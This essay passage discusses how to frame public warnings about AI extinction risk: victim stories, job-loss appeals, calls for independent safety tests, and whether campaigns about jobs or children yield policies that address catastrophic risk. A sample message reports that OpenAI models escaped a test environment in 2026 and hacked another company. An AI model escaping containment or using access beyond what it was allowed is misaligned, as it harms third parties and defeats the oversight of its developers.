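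A personal version of "AI could kill everyone" might be "AI could kill your children." This is just as true, since everyone includes your children, but it adds no information. Telling the story of one victim is another way to make the danger vivid. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which the most compelling of several stories was about a fictional victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. Such a story can make one route to disaster seem more likely than it is. The identifiable victim effect has also replicated poorly, so it is unclear whether the story was compelling because it had a single victim.

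A writer could begin with jobs instead, as in "AI could take your job, and one day your life." This would probably hold more people's attention in the United States. But the sentence makes job loss and extinction look like two stages of the same process, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. AI can replace an accountant by working as its makers intended, whereas extinction would require a disastrous failure or deliberate misuse.

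Finally, the writer can add something to do. "Ask your representative to support independent safety tests" gives readers a remedy, but also suggests that tests would be enough. A version that uses the incident and the remedy, and corrects for what each might wrongly imply, could read:

> In 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and hacked another company. Future systems may be far more capable and much harder to stop. Some AI researchers fear that such systems could kill everyone, while others think this is very unlikely. You can ask your representative to support independent tests of the most powerful systems before companies release them. These tests could catch some dangerous systems, but not all.

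This gives readers more information than the bare warning and a better basis for judging it. But it is 70 words long instead of five, and nobody has tested it. Admitting that tests would miss some systems may make readers less willing to write to anyone. I am still reluctant to drop that admission, because readers who learn later that tests are imperfect may stop trusting the rest.

### What a campaign about jobs might win

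If jobs and children move people more than extinction does, campaigners who fear extinction may talk about jobs and children instead. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend roughly this. They argue that public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and legal liability for AI companies, and that governments could later use the same rules against catastrophic risks.

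The forum post on extinction messages cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Public concern about children helped to produce the act after the death of Molly Russell, a girl whom Instagram's algorithm had shown harmful material. The act gave a regulator broad powers over internet platforms, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. A campaign about one kind of harm can therefore leave behind an institution that deals with other kinds.

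It can also lead to the wrong policy. Suppose parents persuade a government to ban companion chatbots for anyone under 16. That may be a good law, but it would do nothing about a powerful system that a company uses only in its own laboratory. Politicians could then cite the ban as proof that they have dealt with AI, and voters might lose interest. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that campaigns could get no further than age limits or parental controls.

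In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht expects something similar to happen to any broad popular movement for AI safety. Technical arguments about losing control of AI would persuade few people to join, so organisers would have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. Those concerns could then take over the movement, and politicians could satisfy it with rules that meet a general demand for regulation but do little about catastrophic risk.

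Leicht also points out that useful safety policies keep changing with the technology. A movement formed to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would now be demanding something unworkable. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen. Organised campaigns may also make genuine public support look manufactured. Leicht thinks senators who voted down a freeze on state AI laws took public opposition seriously because it looked spontaneous.

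Much of this also counts against a movement built on extinction warnings. Leicht does not object to campaigns about nearer harms as such, but prefers narrow groups that each speak for workers, artists or young people. Such a group can campaign about jobs because its members care about them.

Campaigners whose real aim is to prevent extinction have a harder choice. The August script that Engagious tested began with present problems, including jobs and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face incident, future catastrophes and finally specific policies. That order starts with what people already care about and still includes the danger that most worries these campaigners. But it helps prevent extinction only if the policies at the end would reduce that risk. Independent tests of the most powerful models might reduce it, but a ban on companion chatbots would not.
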